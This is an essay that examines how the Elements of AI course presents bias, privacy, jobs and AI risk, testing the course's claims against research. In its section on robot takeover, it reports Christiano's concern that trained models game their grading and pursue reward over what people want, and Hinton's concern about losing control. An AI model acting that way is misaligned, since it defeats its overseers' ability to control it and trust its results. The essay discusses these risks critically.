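# How the Elements of AI Course Presents AI's Effects on Society: Bias, Privacy, Work and Fake Content

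## The course and its balance of benefits and risks

Elements of AI is a free online course on the basics of artificial intelligence for people with no background in the subject. The University of Helsinki launched it in spring 2018 together with a company. The course website lists that company as MinnaLearn, a Finnish learning firm, while older descriptions, such as the one in the course directory CourseDuck, list it as the technology firm Reaktor. The series has two parts. "Introduction to AI" requires no programming or complicated mathematics, while its sequel, "Building AI", covers the algorithms themselves and suits people who know some Python, a common programming language. The discussion of society comes at the end of "Introduction to AI".

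The course's makers wanted people "to be empowered, not threatened" by AI. Their initial mission was to teach the basics to one percent of Finland's population, or about 55,000 people, according to *Elements of AI has introduced one million people to the basics*, from the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence (FCAI). The lead instructor, Teemu Roos, is a professor of computer science at the University of Helsinki and heads FCAI's education programme. In *from AI Literacy to AI Agency*, Roos (2024) writes that his research field is statistical machine learning, with applications in neuroscience, astrophysics and epidemiology, and that he has taught AI for 15 years. In machine learning, a computer system derives its rules from examples instead of receiving them from a programmer.

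### Sign-ups and completions

The course soon spread beyond Finland. In December 2019, while Finland held the presidency of the European Union, its government offered the course to all member states for free. By the time the University of Helsinki published *Elements of AI has introduced one million people to the basics*, the course was available in 26 languages and had local editions in 30 countries. Sign-ups passed one million in May 2023 and 1.2 million by March 2024, and the website now puts them at over 2 million. About 40% of participants are women, which the course's makers say is more than double the average for computer science courses.

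All of these figures count people who started. The website mentions graduates from over 170 countries but doesn't give the number of graduates. The best indication of how many people finish comes from the Czech Republic. The organisation prg.ai, which runs the Czech edition, reported nearly 18,000 Czech learners in its press release *Popular AI basics course expanded with current topics and resources*. Over 2,300 people had graduated from the Czech version, and another 1,000 Czechs had graduated in other languages. The release put the completion rate at 20% and ranked the country near the top internationally. If 20% is a good result, most people who sign up do not finish. At the Czech rate, two million sign-ups would yield about 400,000 completions, and the real number may well be lower.

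The course is not especially hard to finish. 솔웅 (2018), a Korean software developer who took it in its first months and blogged about it, wrote that a certificate required working through 90% of the course and getting at least half of the exercises right. Learners marked one another's written answers, and 솔웅 found that they accepted almost anything that showed reasonable effort. Some universities nevertheless give credit for the course. KAMK, a Finnish university of applied sciences, offers two credits through the University of Helsinki's Open University (*Elements of AI (2cr)*), and 13 Czech universities gave credits at the time of the press release.

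### Why society comes last

Elements of AI's *Course overview* lists six chapters. The first covers definitions of AI, related fields and some philosophy. The next four cover problem solving (search and games), probability (including the Bayes rule, a formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives), machine learning, and neural networks, which are programs built from many simple connected units loosely modelled on brain cells. The sixth, *Implications*, consists of "About predicting the future", "The societal implications of AI" and a summary, with one exercise each.

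The course touches on society at the start through three applications that affect most people's lives: self-driving cars, image and video processing, and recommendation systems, which choose what each user of a service sees. But the course team deliberately keeps this first discussion short. Elements of AI's *The societal implications of AI* explains that the team could cover the subject only to a limited extent before learners had the technical concepts to ground it, and that learners who have those concepts are much better placed to join a "rational discussion" of AI's effects.

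Parts of the chapter support this. When the team asks what would count as an explanation of an automated decision, they compare two methods from the machine learning chapter, and a reader who had skipped that chapter would not follow the comparison. Much of the rest needs no mathematics. A reader can understand that a hiring tool may copy the prejudices of the people whose decisions it learned from without knowing the Bayes rule. The completion figures also show a drawback of the order, since a learner who gives up halfway has likely seen a good deal of probability and very little about the four effects the chapter covers, which are bias, privacy, work and fabricated evidence.

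### Which version

The course's section on the societal implications of AI has the same wording, including small grammatical errors, in copies from 2018 and 2025. The earlier copy comes from 솔웅, who posted all three parts of the last chapter in English, with a Korean translation, between 27 and 29 June 2018. The later one is a copy of the official English page stored in September 2025.

This is odd, because a major update falls between the two dates. prg.ai described it as the most significant so far, a response to large language models and the spread of tools such as ChatGPT. According to prg.ai, the makers had extended subjects including ethics and societal implications, and revised the recommended reading in every chapter. The press release is undated, but it places the millionth learner in "this May" and mentions an event that November, so it probably dates from late 2023.

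The examples of fabricated evidence on the 2025 English page are still Face2Face, a system that transfers one person's facial expressions to another person's face in a video, and Lyrebird, a voice-imitation tool whose output the team describes as audibly robotic. The page does not mention ChatGPT. Perhaps the new material went into other sections or the reading lists, or reached only some translations. Editions do differ, since the Irish site of Elements of AI directs visitors to the global version for the most up-to-date text. The overview now shows 25 exercises, down from 26 in the 2018 text, and the missing one seems to have come from the chapter on neural networks. It is unclear what the update changed in the course's treatment of society. The wording on record for the part on prediction and the summary dates from June 2018 and may have been edited since.

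### Predicting the future

The course team opens the last chapter by declining to predict AI's future. They write that people often ask scientists for forecasts and roll their eyes when they get none, but that anyone who claims to know the future of AI and its effects on society deserves suspicion. They blame the media for rewarding extreme predictions, from a utopia in which nobody needs to work to the end of humanity in 20 or 30 years.

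To help learners tell good forecasts from bad, the course cites political scientist Philip Tetlock's study, conducted between 1984 and 2003, of what makes predictions accurate. Tetlock divided forecasters into "hedgehogs", who have one big idea, and "foxes", who have many small ones. The foxes did clearly better, especially over the long term. The course advises learners to prefer balanced, carefully justified sources and to be wary of people who explain everything with a single argument.

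The other lesson comes from history. In the 1960s many researchers expected neural networks to solve all of AI's problems, and in the 1980s people had the same hopes for expert systems, which apply rules written by hand. Both times, difficulties that had looked minor proved too much for the methods of the day. Neural networks struggled with nonlinear problems and with the number of parameters they needed, while expert systems could not handle uncertainty or common sense. Interest and research effort then moved elsewhere, a slump that the field calls an "AI winter". The team leaves open whether another one will follow and expects AI to stay important even if progress stops. Neural networks later came back, and the team credits them with much of the current boom. This history is therefore also a reason to be wary of pessimism, though the team does not draw that conclusion.

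After this caution, the team predicts that "the Terminator isn't coming" and that AI will continue to be all around us, in music, shopping, news and science.

### The case against a robot takeover

In James Cameron's 1984 film *The Terminator*, a defence system becomes conscious and wipes out most of humanity. The team also considers a version without consciousness, in which people tell a highly intelligent system to make as many paper clips as possible. Once the system has used up the energy and raw materials available to it, it could get more by killing everyone and taking the resources they use. The team considers both stories extremely unlikely, for two reasons.

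Elements of AI argues that human-level machine intelligence, though not impossible, will not emerge by accident from narrow methods, meaning methods that each handle one kind of task. It describes AI methods as automated reasoning that combines understandable principles with a lot of input data. It says it takes a very lively imagination to picture linear regression (fitting a straight line to data), the Go-playing program AlphaGo or even a deep neural network waking up and turning into a superintelligence.

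Elements of AI also argues against the "singularity", the idea that a system could rewrite itself to become more intelligent at an ever faster rate. It says that research gets harder as it advances, and that human science keeps progressing only because a whole society puts in ever more effort, with resources the machine would not have. It adds that people still decide how to use technology, and that each advance in AI makes them better at controlling its risks.

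On the paper clip scenario, Elements of AI acknowledges that it is very hard to specify a system's goals so that they match human values, which it calls the value alignment problem. But it argues that a system clever enough to defeat humanity would surely also realise that nobody who asks for paper clips wants the planet turned into a factory. It concludes that the Terminator is a red herring that draws attention away from nuclear weapons, lack of democracy, environmental catastrophes and climate change, as well as from the problems AI does cause.

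Some of the best-known people in the field now disagree sharply. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has warned for years that AI systems could take control away from people. Training rewards models for high scores rather than for actually helping people, so models can learn to game the grading. His worry does not depend on AI becoming conscious or hating humanity. Geoffrey Hinton, who did much of the early work on neural networks, has argued since 2023 that superintelligence may arrive sooner than most researchers used to expect and that nobody knows how to control it.

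Christiano's point challenges the weakest step in the course's argument. A very intelligent system probably would understand what people meant by "make paper clips", but if its training rewarded something else, it might pursue that reward anyway. Hinton's view contradicts the assumption that control improves along with capability. The argument from accident also does not cover laboratories that deliberately set out to build general systems. The observation that research gets harder as it goes on holds up better. It is a reason to doubt an explosive rise in intelligence, though a system could become dangerous without one.

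None of this shows that a takeover is coming, and warnings of one deserve the scrutiny the course recommends for forecasts in general. But the heading "the Terminator isn't coming" was too confident by the team's own standard.

### A bright future, on conditions

In the summary, the team writes that "everything that we have learned about AI suggests that the future is bright". They expect new and better services, and higher productivity that leads to good results overall. But they write that this will happen only if society carefully considers the implications and makes sure AI's power serves the common good.

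The course describes what meeting this condition requires. Society should avoid algorithmic bias so that automated decisions reduce discrimination instead of increasing it. People should learn to be critical of what they see, and researchers should develop methods to detect fraud. Privacy needs legal protection with strict penalties. The benefits should reach everyone, not only an "AI elite" that can afford the latest technology. Most of this is a matter of policy, so the course calls the most important decisions political.

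The course supports the hopeful half of its summary much less than the worried half. The preceding chapters teach techniques, such as calculating the probability of rain in Helsinki, which don't show whether productivity gains spread through an economy. The section on society is mostly about problems, with some reassurance about new kinds of work. The team also doesn't say how to tell whether society has considered the implications carefully enough, so it is hard to imagine an outcome that would prove the forecast wrong. The forecast works better as encouragement, and the team seems to intend it that way, since they tell learners to speak up about risks and opportunities and not to wait for someone else to react. They end with a line from John Connor, the hero of the Terminator films, about there being no fate except the one people make for themselves.

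The written exercises are also encouraging in spirit. In the part on prediction, learners search the web for pictures of "AI" and consider whether the results represent it accurately. After the section on society, they find an article about AI in a field that interests them and explain its central idea in a paragraph. They then judge, with reasons, how accurate its statements about AI are and whether the implications it draws are realistic. This exercise comes closest to testing what the course promises, and KAMK's study guide lists critical evaluation of AI news as a learning outcome. In the last exercise, learners describe how AI will affect their own future at work and in everyday life, including both the positive and the possible negative effects. They do not have to weigh the two against each other or support either with evidence.

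## Algorithmic bias and privacy

Bias and privacy problems both arise from the data that organisations hold about people. Elements of AI uses "algorithmic bias" for a tendency to discriminate by ethnicity, gender or other factors in automated decisions, such as those on job applications and bank loans. According to the course, the main cause is human bias in the data. If managers favoured men in the past, a system trained on their decisions may learn to favour men too. Deleting gender or ethnicity from the data may not help, because the applicant's name or address can reveal it. Researchers call such information a proxy.

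In an example with invented numbers, a firm has records of 100 men and 100 women, all equally qualified, who applied for the same job. Its managers accepted 60 of the men and 30 of the women. The firm deletes gender from the records and trains a system on the rest, which includes each applicant's college. 80 of the women and 10 of the men went to a college that used to admit only women. The managers accepted 24 of those women and 6 of those men, or 33% of the 90 applicants from that college. They accepted 6 women and 54 men from the other 110 applicants, or 55%. The system learns that this college predicts rejection, although the managers never considered it.

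If the next 200 applicants resemble these, the system will give the women an average score of 38% and the men 52%, which is half the earlier gap. But if the firm interviews everyone who scores above 50%, 90 of the men and only 20 of the women will get an interview, a wider gap than the managers produced. The ten men from the wrong college won't get an interview either.

The computer scientist Žliobaitė, who teaches fair machine learning, says in the University of Helsinki's *Artificial intelligence is a good servant but a poor master* (2021) that an algorithm cannot correct existing biases by itself, so people have to teach it society's rules separately. They can also test how much each variable affects the outcome. Comparing outcomes for men and women requires knowing each applicant's gender, so a firm that deletes this data makes its own bias harder to find.

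### The course's cases and their sources

The course gives three real cases without citing studies for them. One is that online advertisers like Google tend to show women ads for lower-paid jobs than they show men. This claim probably comes from a May 2014 experiment reported in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*. Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014) created 1,000 simulated web users and set half to female and half to male on Google's page for editing advertising profiles. All of them visited 100 employment websites and then collected the ads that Google placed on the Times of India site. The male users saw ads for a coaching service for "$200k+" executive jobs 1,852 times, and the female users saw them 318 times. A program trained on the ads of 900 users predicted the gender of the other 100 with 93% accuracy, so the difference between the ads shown to men and women is very unlikely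 to be due to chance.

However, this was the only one of five gender experiments with a statistically significant result. When the researchers repeated it in July, the coaching ads appeared only 48 times, down from 2,170. All 48 went to male users, but that was too few to draw a conclusion. The May result also rests mostly on two ads for one service, and the researchers could not tell whether Google or the advertiser was responsible. The study is convincing evidence that the difference occurred once, but the course presents it as a general tendency. The course also says that women see more ads for badly paid jobs, whereas the study found that they saw fewer ads for well-paid ones.

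The case of names that sound African American has firmer support. For *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, Sweeney (2013) searched google.com and reuters.com in the autumn of 2012 for 2,184 full names, with first names that American parents had given mainly to black babies or mainly to white babies. Many searches brought up ads for Instant Checkmate, a seller of public records. Some of these ads were neutral and others suggested an arrest, whether or not the company had an arrest record for anyone of that name. On reuters.com, 60% of the company's ads beside black-sounding names contained the word "arrest", compared with 48% beside white-sounding names. On google.com, 92% of the ads beside black-sounding names suggested an arrest, compared with 80% beside white-sounding names. There were exceptions, such as Dustin, a mostly white name that drew "arrest" ads 81% of the time on reuters.com.

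The course describes a difference in how often an ad for a criminal records tool appears. This matches the results on google.com, where 366 of the company's 432 ads appeared beside black-sounding names. On reuters.com, the company's ads appeared about equally often beside both groups of names, but the wording differed between the groups.

Sweeney left the cause open but described one possibility. An advertiser could give Google several texts for the same search. Google weighted them equally at first, then showed the texts that drew more clicks more often. In an example that again uses invented numbers, readers click an "arrest" text 6 times in 1,000 and a neutral one 5 times in 1,000. If the system multiplies each text's weight by its click rate after each round, the "arrest" text gets 86% of the views after ten rounds, so a slight prejudice among readers becomes a large difference in what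 everyone sees. Instant Checkmate said it had supplied the same texts for groups of last names, regardless of first name. If so, clicks become a more likely explanation, though Sweeney also considered the way Google stored ads for quick delivery.

Elements of AI illustrates this kind of feedback with LinkedIn. When a user searched for "Andrea", the site asked whether they meant "Andrew", and the course says that each click on Andrew's profile out of curiosity would boost him further. Day (2016), in *How LinkedIn's search engine may reflect a gender bias*, found that searches for at least a dozen of the most common female names in the United States prompted suggestions of similar male names, while searches for the 100 most common male names prompted no female ones. A search for "Stephanie Williams" produced the suggestion "Stephen Williams", even though about 2,500 profiles had the name Stephanie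 Williams.

LinkedIn told Day that the suggestions came from the habits of past searchers. A week later it stopped suggesting other names to people who searched for a full name, according to Cooney's *LinkedIn Tweaks Search Algorithm After Report Suggests Gender Bias*. The company then said the algorithm was based on how often words appeared in past searches and member profiles, and denied that gender played a role. This account doesn't mention clicks on profiles, so the feedback loop is the course's own conjecture. A simple count could have the same effect if people search for Andrew more often and the software takes Andrea for a typing error. The denial is also a weak defence, since a rule can ignore gender and still treat women's names as mistakes. LinkedIn made its change in September 2016, well before the course launched and described the problem as "already affecting people today".

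### Bias without biased records

Past prejudice does not explain every gap. *Algorithmic Bias?* (Lambrecht and Tucker, 2018) describes a Facebook ad for information about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, which ran in 191 countries. The ad was targeted at both men and women aged 18 and over, but over 20% more men than women saw it. The difference was largest between the ages of 25 and 54.

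The researchers checked whether the system had learned this from users' behaviour. It had not, because women who saw the ad clicked on it more often than men did (0.167% of views against 0.131%). Women were not scarce on Facebook either. The researchers then compared countries, using World Bank figures on women's education, work and legal equality, and found no sign that the gap varied with local attitudes.

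Prices offered a better explanation. Advertisers bid for each view, and women's views cost more, probably because women control much household spending and shops compete for their attention. A system that buys the cheapest views will therefore buy more men's views. Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men* puts the difference at a tiny fraction of a cent, on a price of around 12 cents per click, but Tucker argues that such differences add up. The price evidence comes from a separate dataset, not a randomised experiment, so it is less direct than the evidence against the other explanations. Still, the researchers found that ads on three other platforms were also shown to more men than women.

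This case weakens the course's advice, though it does not refute the course's claim that biased data is the main cause of algorithmic bias. Cleaning up old records could not have removed the gap, and publishing the algorithm would have revealed only an instruction to keep costs down. Lambrecht and Tucker also tried the obvious repair, running separate campaigns for men and women, but the platform refused because American law forbids aiming job ads at one gender.

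*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) audits 14 language models in the role of recruiter, using over 24,000 paired job postings per model. It adapts a method economists use to test employers, which is to send them matched applications under names that suggest different races or genders. Among OpenAI's models, the racial gap went from 2.12 percentage points in favour of white applicants in 2023 to 0.61 points in favour of black applicants in 2024, and was no longer measurable in 2026. GPT-3.5-turbo, an early model, favoured men by 1.92 points, while models from 2024 onwards favoured women or neither gender.

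The companies probably changed how they select data or adjust their models after initial training, since the historical record of who got hired did not reverse in a year. The course's account leaves out this later adjustment. The researchers consider bias in either direction unfair. Employers can learn little about this year's model from a test of last year's.

### The right to an explanation

Elements of AI presents the lack of transparency as the main difficulty in using machine learning instead of hand-written rules. Companies treat their algorithms and data as trade secrets, and even with full access it can be hard to find what led to a discriminatory decision. The course describes the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, in force since 2018, as a major step forward. The course lists three rights under the GDPR: to see the data a company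 holds about you, to have the data deleted unless the company is obliged to keep them, and to receive an explanation of how the company processes them. Roos said in 2021 that the GDPR had worked surprisingly well.

The course then discusses what would count as an explanation. A nearest neighbour classifier classifies a new case by the most similar past cases, so a bank could tell a rejected applicant that people like her had failed to repay. Logistic regression gives each fact a weight, which the bank could show her. A deep neural network may have millions of weights, and listing them all would not help anyone understand the decision.

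The existence of a right to explanation was disputed before the course appeared. In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the right appears only in Recital 71, part of the law's non-binding preamble. The binding articles require "meaningful information about the logic involved", which the three scholars read as a general description of the system rather than reasons for a particular decision. They also pointed out that the relevant provisions apply to decisions made solely by automated means, with legal or similarly serious effects.

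The EU's Court of Justice settled much of this in February 2025, in the case Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The company might instead tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. If it claims a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interests against hers.

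This answers much of the course's question. The weights of a logistic regression are not a sufficient explanation by themselves, and a company can explain a neural network's decision if it can say what would have changed it. But the course overstates the right when it says that companies such as Facebook and Google must explain their algorithmic decision making in general, because most choices about which post or ad to show have no legal or similarly serious effect on anyone.

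The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a right to an explanation of the role a high-risk AI system played in a decision, even when a person made the final decision. Covered uses include hiring and credit scoring. The EU has since moved to postpone the main rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, so the GDPR, as the court interprets it, is the firmer basis for a claim in late 2026.

Explanations are also a limited remedy for bias. In the invented hiring example, a rejected woman might learn that her college counted against her, but not that it counted against 80 women and 10 men. Finding that out requires comparing many applicants, similar to the comparisons in the audits of advertising and language models.

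### What companies record

The course distinguishes two privacy issues: the recording of people's behaviour and the identification of people in supposedly anonymous data. Shops once used loyalty cards to learn what customers bought. Technology companies can now record every click, every scroll and how long someone looks at each item.

The course says that a search for flights to Barcelona leads to ads for hotels there because websites can access a visitor's browsing history. Such ads are familiar, but the explanation is wrong, because a website cannot normally read the list of pages stored in a browser. Datta and colleagues explain that advertising networks place tracking code on many websites and so build up a wider view of each user.

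Elements of AI adds that this logging is "not yet AI". That is true of the recording itself, but companies record people's behaviour to draw conclusions about them, and some of those conclusions are sensitive. Datta and colleagues ran another experiment in which they sent 500 simulated users to websites about substance abuse. Ads for a rehabilitation centre then made up 16% of the ads these users saw, while a control group saw none. Google's settings page, which is meant to show people what Google has inferred about them, listed no interests for any of the 500.

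### Finding a person in anonymous data

De-anonymisation means identifying the person a supposedly anonymous record describes. The course's classic example is a request for the average salary of everyone born in a certain year who lives in a certain postcode. If only one person fits, the average is that person's salary. If two people fit, each can work out the other's salary. For example, someone who earns 3,000 euros a month and sees an average of 3,400 knows that the other person earns 3,800.

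Refusing to answer queries about small groups gives only limited protection, because two averages that seem harmless separately can together reveal one person's salary. For example, 20 people might have an average salary of 3,500 euros in January. If one moves away and the remaining 19, whose pay has not changed, average 3,450 euros in February, the totals are 70,000 and 65,550 euros, so the person who left earned 4,450 euros.

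The course's more subtle example is a set of film ratings that Netflix published in 2006 for a competition to improve its recommendations. According to the course, the set held 10 million ratings by some 500,000 users, and researchers showed that many of these users can be linked to accounts on the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), where people rate films publicly. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) reports 100,480,507 ratings from 480,189 subscribers, about ten times as many ratings as the course gives.

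The researchers also matched far fewer people than the course implies. IMDb's terms of service restricted automated collection, so they tested only a few dozen IMDb users and matched two of them to records in the Netflix data. Both matches were very strong, at 28 and 15 standard deviations ahead of the next best candidate, but the researchers could not confirm them. They called the work a proof of concept and said it did not show what share of IMDb users could be identified.

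Narayanan and Shmatikov's larger result does support the course's point. Most people have rated only a tiny fraction of all films, and almost everyone has rated a few obscure ones, so hardly any two records look alike. The researchers could single out 99% of the records from eight ratings and their dates, even if two of the ratings were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. For 68%, two ratings with dates accurate to three days were enough, which someone might learn by chatting with a colleague about films. Netflix had assured the public that it had removed all identifying information, but this was true only in the narrow sense of names and addresses. The researchers argued that the records could still reveal a person's politics or sexuality, which is also the reason the course gives for why the case matters.

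### What differential privacy guarantees

Elements of AI mentions differential privacy as a field that aims to keep results "sufficiently coarse" to prevent anyone from recovering the individual data behind them. The actual guarantee, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, is about probabilities. Take two sets of data, D and D′, that differ in one person's record. A randomised method M of answering questions is differentially private if, for every set S of possible answers,

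Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The number ε sets how strong the protection is. At ε = 0.1, the contents of one person's record can make any answer at most about 11% more likely, so an observer learns very little about that record from the answer.

The usual way to achieve this is to add random noise. If nobody earns more than 10,000 euros a month, one person's record can shift the average of 20 people by at most 500 euros. The noise has to be on the scale of that shift divided by ε. With ε = 0.1, that is 5,000 euros, which makes the answer useless. For 20,000 people, the same protection takes noise of only about 5 euros, so the average of a large group stays accurate while each person's record is protected. Repeated questions weaken the protection because the values of ε add up. A company can also choose a large ε and truthfully advertise differential privacy while guaranteeing very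 little.

The guarantee also does not cover what others can infer about a person from general patterns. If a survey shows that nearly everyone in a profession earns about the same, others can estimate what a member earns, even if that person did not take part in the survey.

### Identifying people from what they type

Differential privacy protects people whose data is used in statistics, but not people whose own online behaviour identifies them. The course mentions research at the University of Helsinki showing that the short intervals between keystrokes can identify a user, so a website that has recorded someone's typing once might recognise that person later without a login.

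By 2026, people's own writing could put their privacy at risk. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Simon Lermen, Daniel Paleka and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could link pseudonymous accounts to their owners, or to other accounts of the same person, using material from the forums Hacker News and Reddit. In the best case, the models found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches they proposed were correct. The best older method found almost none. The researchers concluded that the effort needed to identify someone no longer protects people who write under a pseudonym. They could only test accounts whose owners or counterparts they already knew, and some of these belonged to people who had openly linked their profiles, so the success rate may be lower for more careful writers.

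## Changes to work

Elements of AI presents AI as the latest step in a long history of automation. An early human who cracked bones open with a sharp rock gained time for other things. The steam engine reduced the need for horses and horsemen, and the computer reduced the need for typists and manual accounting. Elements of AI says that each time, people found new work that was less repetitive and more creative.

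The team worries that work may now change too fast, and more within one person's career than ever before. Jobs such as driving a truck or taxi might disappear within a few years, which could cause mass unemployment if people had no time to retrain. The team's main remedy is a broad education that prepares young people for many different jobs. They also call for lifelong learning and learning at work. Shorter working hours would spread the work among more people, but the team expects this to require public policy because economic pressure pushes people to work more.

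### What followed earlier automation

People did find new work, but it was often more repetitive than the old. *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) describes a workshop where two men made a plough in 11 operations and 118 hours of labour. A mechanised factory needed only 3.75 hours, but it divided the job into 97 tasks among 52 workers. Nineteenth-century machines mostly replaced skilled craftsmen and created jobs for unskilled people. Machinery began to favour skilled workers only towards the end of the century.

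Historians also disagree about how soon British workers gained from industrialisation. Frey and Osborne cite one estimate that real wages nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850, and another that they stagnated for the first half of the nineteenth century while output per worker grew. If the second is right, many people's real wages barely rose during their working lives.

Another problem with relying on history is that earlier machines could do only some kinds of work, so people moved to tasks that machines could not do. If AI systems can learn the new tasks as well, employers may have little reason to hire people for them, and past experience is not enough to determine whether this will happen.

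The team worries about the speed of change, but one could object that cost, law and public resistance make firms slow to adopt new technology. Slow change can still do great harm. The IMF's *Technology's Bifurcated Bite* (2023) warns that the transition could last decades, or be effectively permanent for some workers, even if society as a whole gains.

### The estimate that 47% of jobs are at risk

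The course team is sceptical of precise forecasts of job losses and focuses its criticism on Frey and Osborne's estimate that 47% of US jobs are at risk from computers. Frey and Osborne, both at the University of Oxford, started with 70 occupations. With a group of machine learning researchers, they read descriptions of each occupation's tasks and labelled it 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do all of them and 0 if not. They chose only occupations whose labels they felt confident about.

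Frey and Osborne then took nine ratings of each occupation from a US Labor Department database, covering abilities they thought machines would struggle with, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. They fitted a statistical model called a Gaussian process classifier to the ratings and the 70 labels, and used it to estimate a probability of automation for all 702 occupations in the study. They called a probability above 0.7 high risk and one below 0.3 low risk. High-risk occupations made up 47% of US employment in 2010, medium-risk ones 19% and low-risk ones 33%.

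The course team compares this to holding up a wet finger to feel the wind. They are right that the labels were subjective, but Frey and Osborne did test the model. They trained it on half of the labelled occupations and had it predict the labels of the other half, repeating this 100 times. It scored almost 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This shows the labels were consistent with the ratings, but not that they were correct. If the experts shared a mistaken idea of what machines can do, the model would reproduce the mistake. The American Action Forum, a US policy institute, likewise objects that choosing occupations everyone agrees on does not remove bias.

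Some of the model's results also differed from the experts' labels. Osborne's slides, hosted by the Future of Life Institute, show that the experts labelled waiters as not automatable, but the model gave them a 0.94 probability of automation. The experts labelled judicial law clerks as automatable, but the model gave them only 0.41. Frey and Osborne expected some disagreement because they treated the labels as imperfect measurements, but waiters still count towards the 47%.

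The complaint about false precision is fair too. The study covered about 138 million jobs, so if an occupation with two million workers moved from 0.69 to 0.71, the 47% estimate would rise by 1.4 percentage points. The team also quotes an intimidating sentence about a "Cobb-Douglas production function", an equation for how labour and computers together produce output. The 47% calculation doesn't use this equation, so readers can judge the estimate without it.

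The team's complaint about headlines is the fairest of the three, because Frey and Osborne wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". The only timeframe they gave was "perhaps a decade or two", and they left out regulation, future wages and the price of equipment.

The course team thinks such studies are valuable mainly for showing which kinds of jobs are more at risk. A working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, *Rethinking Automation Risk* (2026), gives this some support. Between 2019 and 2024, employment in high-risk and moderate-risk occupations did worse than in low-risk ones, although wages rose in all three groups. But the pandemic hit restaurants and shops hard in those years, so automation may not be the reason. The paper also uses a newer measure, which scores occupations by how well AI suits their tasks, based on how people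 use Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Occupations with high scores gained both jobs and pay overall.

### Counting tasks instead of occupations

The course team overlooks a more serious problem with the estimate. Frey and Osborne treated everyone in an occupation as doing the same work. Suppose 100 bookkeepers have an average risk of 74%. An estimate for whole occupations counts all 100 jobs as high risk because the average is above the 70% line. But suppose 40 of the bookkeepers only enter figures and have a risk of 92%, while the other 60 also advise clients and have a risk of 62%. The average is still 74%, but only 40 jobs are at high risk. In an occupation with an average just below the line, estimating the risk of each job separately could raise the count instead.

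In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) used a survey of what individual workers do and estimated that 9% of US jobs were at high risk of automation. The average across 21 countries was also 9%, and national figures ranged from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a 98% chance of automation, yet only 24% of these clerks did their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. For shop salespeople, whose chance of automation was put at 92%, the figure was 4%.

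However, the 9% figure depends on the same data as the 47% figure, because Arntz and colleagues started from Frey and Osborne's probabilities and estimated how they varied with people's tasks. If the experts in Oxford misjudged what machines could do, both figures are wrong. Part of the drop may also be a statistical effect, because this kind of model tends to pull extreme values towards the middle, so fewer jobs cross the 70% line.

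Frey and Osborne responded to task counting in their 2023 reappraisal, *Generative AI and the Future of Work*. They point out that lamplighters lost their jobs once a substation could switch on electric street lights, even though nobody had built a robot that could carry a ladder and climb lampposts. A count of the tasks a machine could copy would have missed this, because engineers changed the way the work was done.

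In 2013, Frey and Osborne considered creative and social work mostly safe from automation, and put journalists, software engineers and art directors at low risk. Ten years later, they thought AI could do many social tasks that take place online, as well as creative work that recombines existing ideas. They still expected personal relationships and truly original work to remain with people. The course team's forecast that more people will move into research, creative work and contact with others resembles Frey and Osborne's 2013 view, and it has the same weakness because it doesn't account for the creative and social tasks they later thought AI could do.

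### Self-driving cars

The course team wrote that self-driving cars were probably not yet quite as safe as an average human driver. By 2026 this was out of date, at least for Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, studied about 50 million miles of Waymo's driving. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the study found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

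Waymo reports that over more than 270 million miles, up to the end of June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. It puts the reduction in serious crashes at 55, which implies about 3 instead of 58. Although 3 is a small number, even 9 would mean a reduction of 84%. In an earlier study over 56.7 million miles, Waymo found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists.

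There are reasons to be cautious about Waymo's safety results. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, points out that crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as an exception. Waymo's figures also come from five areas with mild winters and do not cover trucks. Still, the independent study and the company's data both show Waymos to be safer than human drivers, and the gap is large.

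A safe self-driving car does not necessarily replace a driver. Elements of AI rightly points out that truck and taxi drivers also check the vehicle, handle goods, negotiate with customers and look after passengers and cargo. Some of these tasks may be harder to automate than the driving. But a company can reorganise the work, as with the lamplighters. A taxi firm can take payment through an app and have depot staff clean and inspect the cars, but a truck driver who unloads at a different shop every hour is harder to replace.

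In 2023, Frey and Osborne expected self-driving vehicles to stay mainly in structured places such as ports, mines and warehouses, because people do not tolerate fatal mistakes on public roads. This forecast was too cautious, as Waymo's cars now drive in ordinary city traffic on a large scale. The safety figures do not show how many drivers have lost work as a result.

### Customer service

The course team expected helpdesks to be cheap to automate, but automation was held back because systems could not reliably recognise speech or work out the grammar of a sentence, and lacked the reasoning needed to solve a customer's problem. These systems worked only in narrow areas, such as booking a restaurant table or a haircut.

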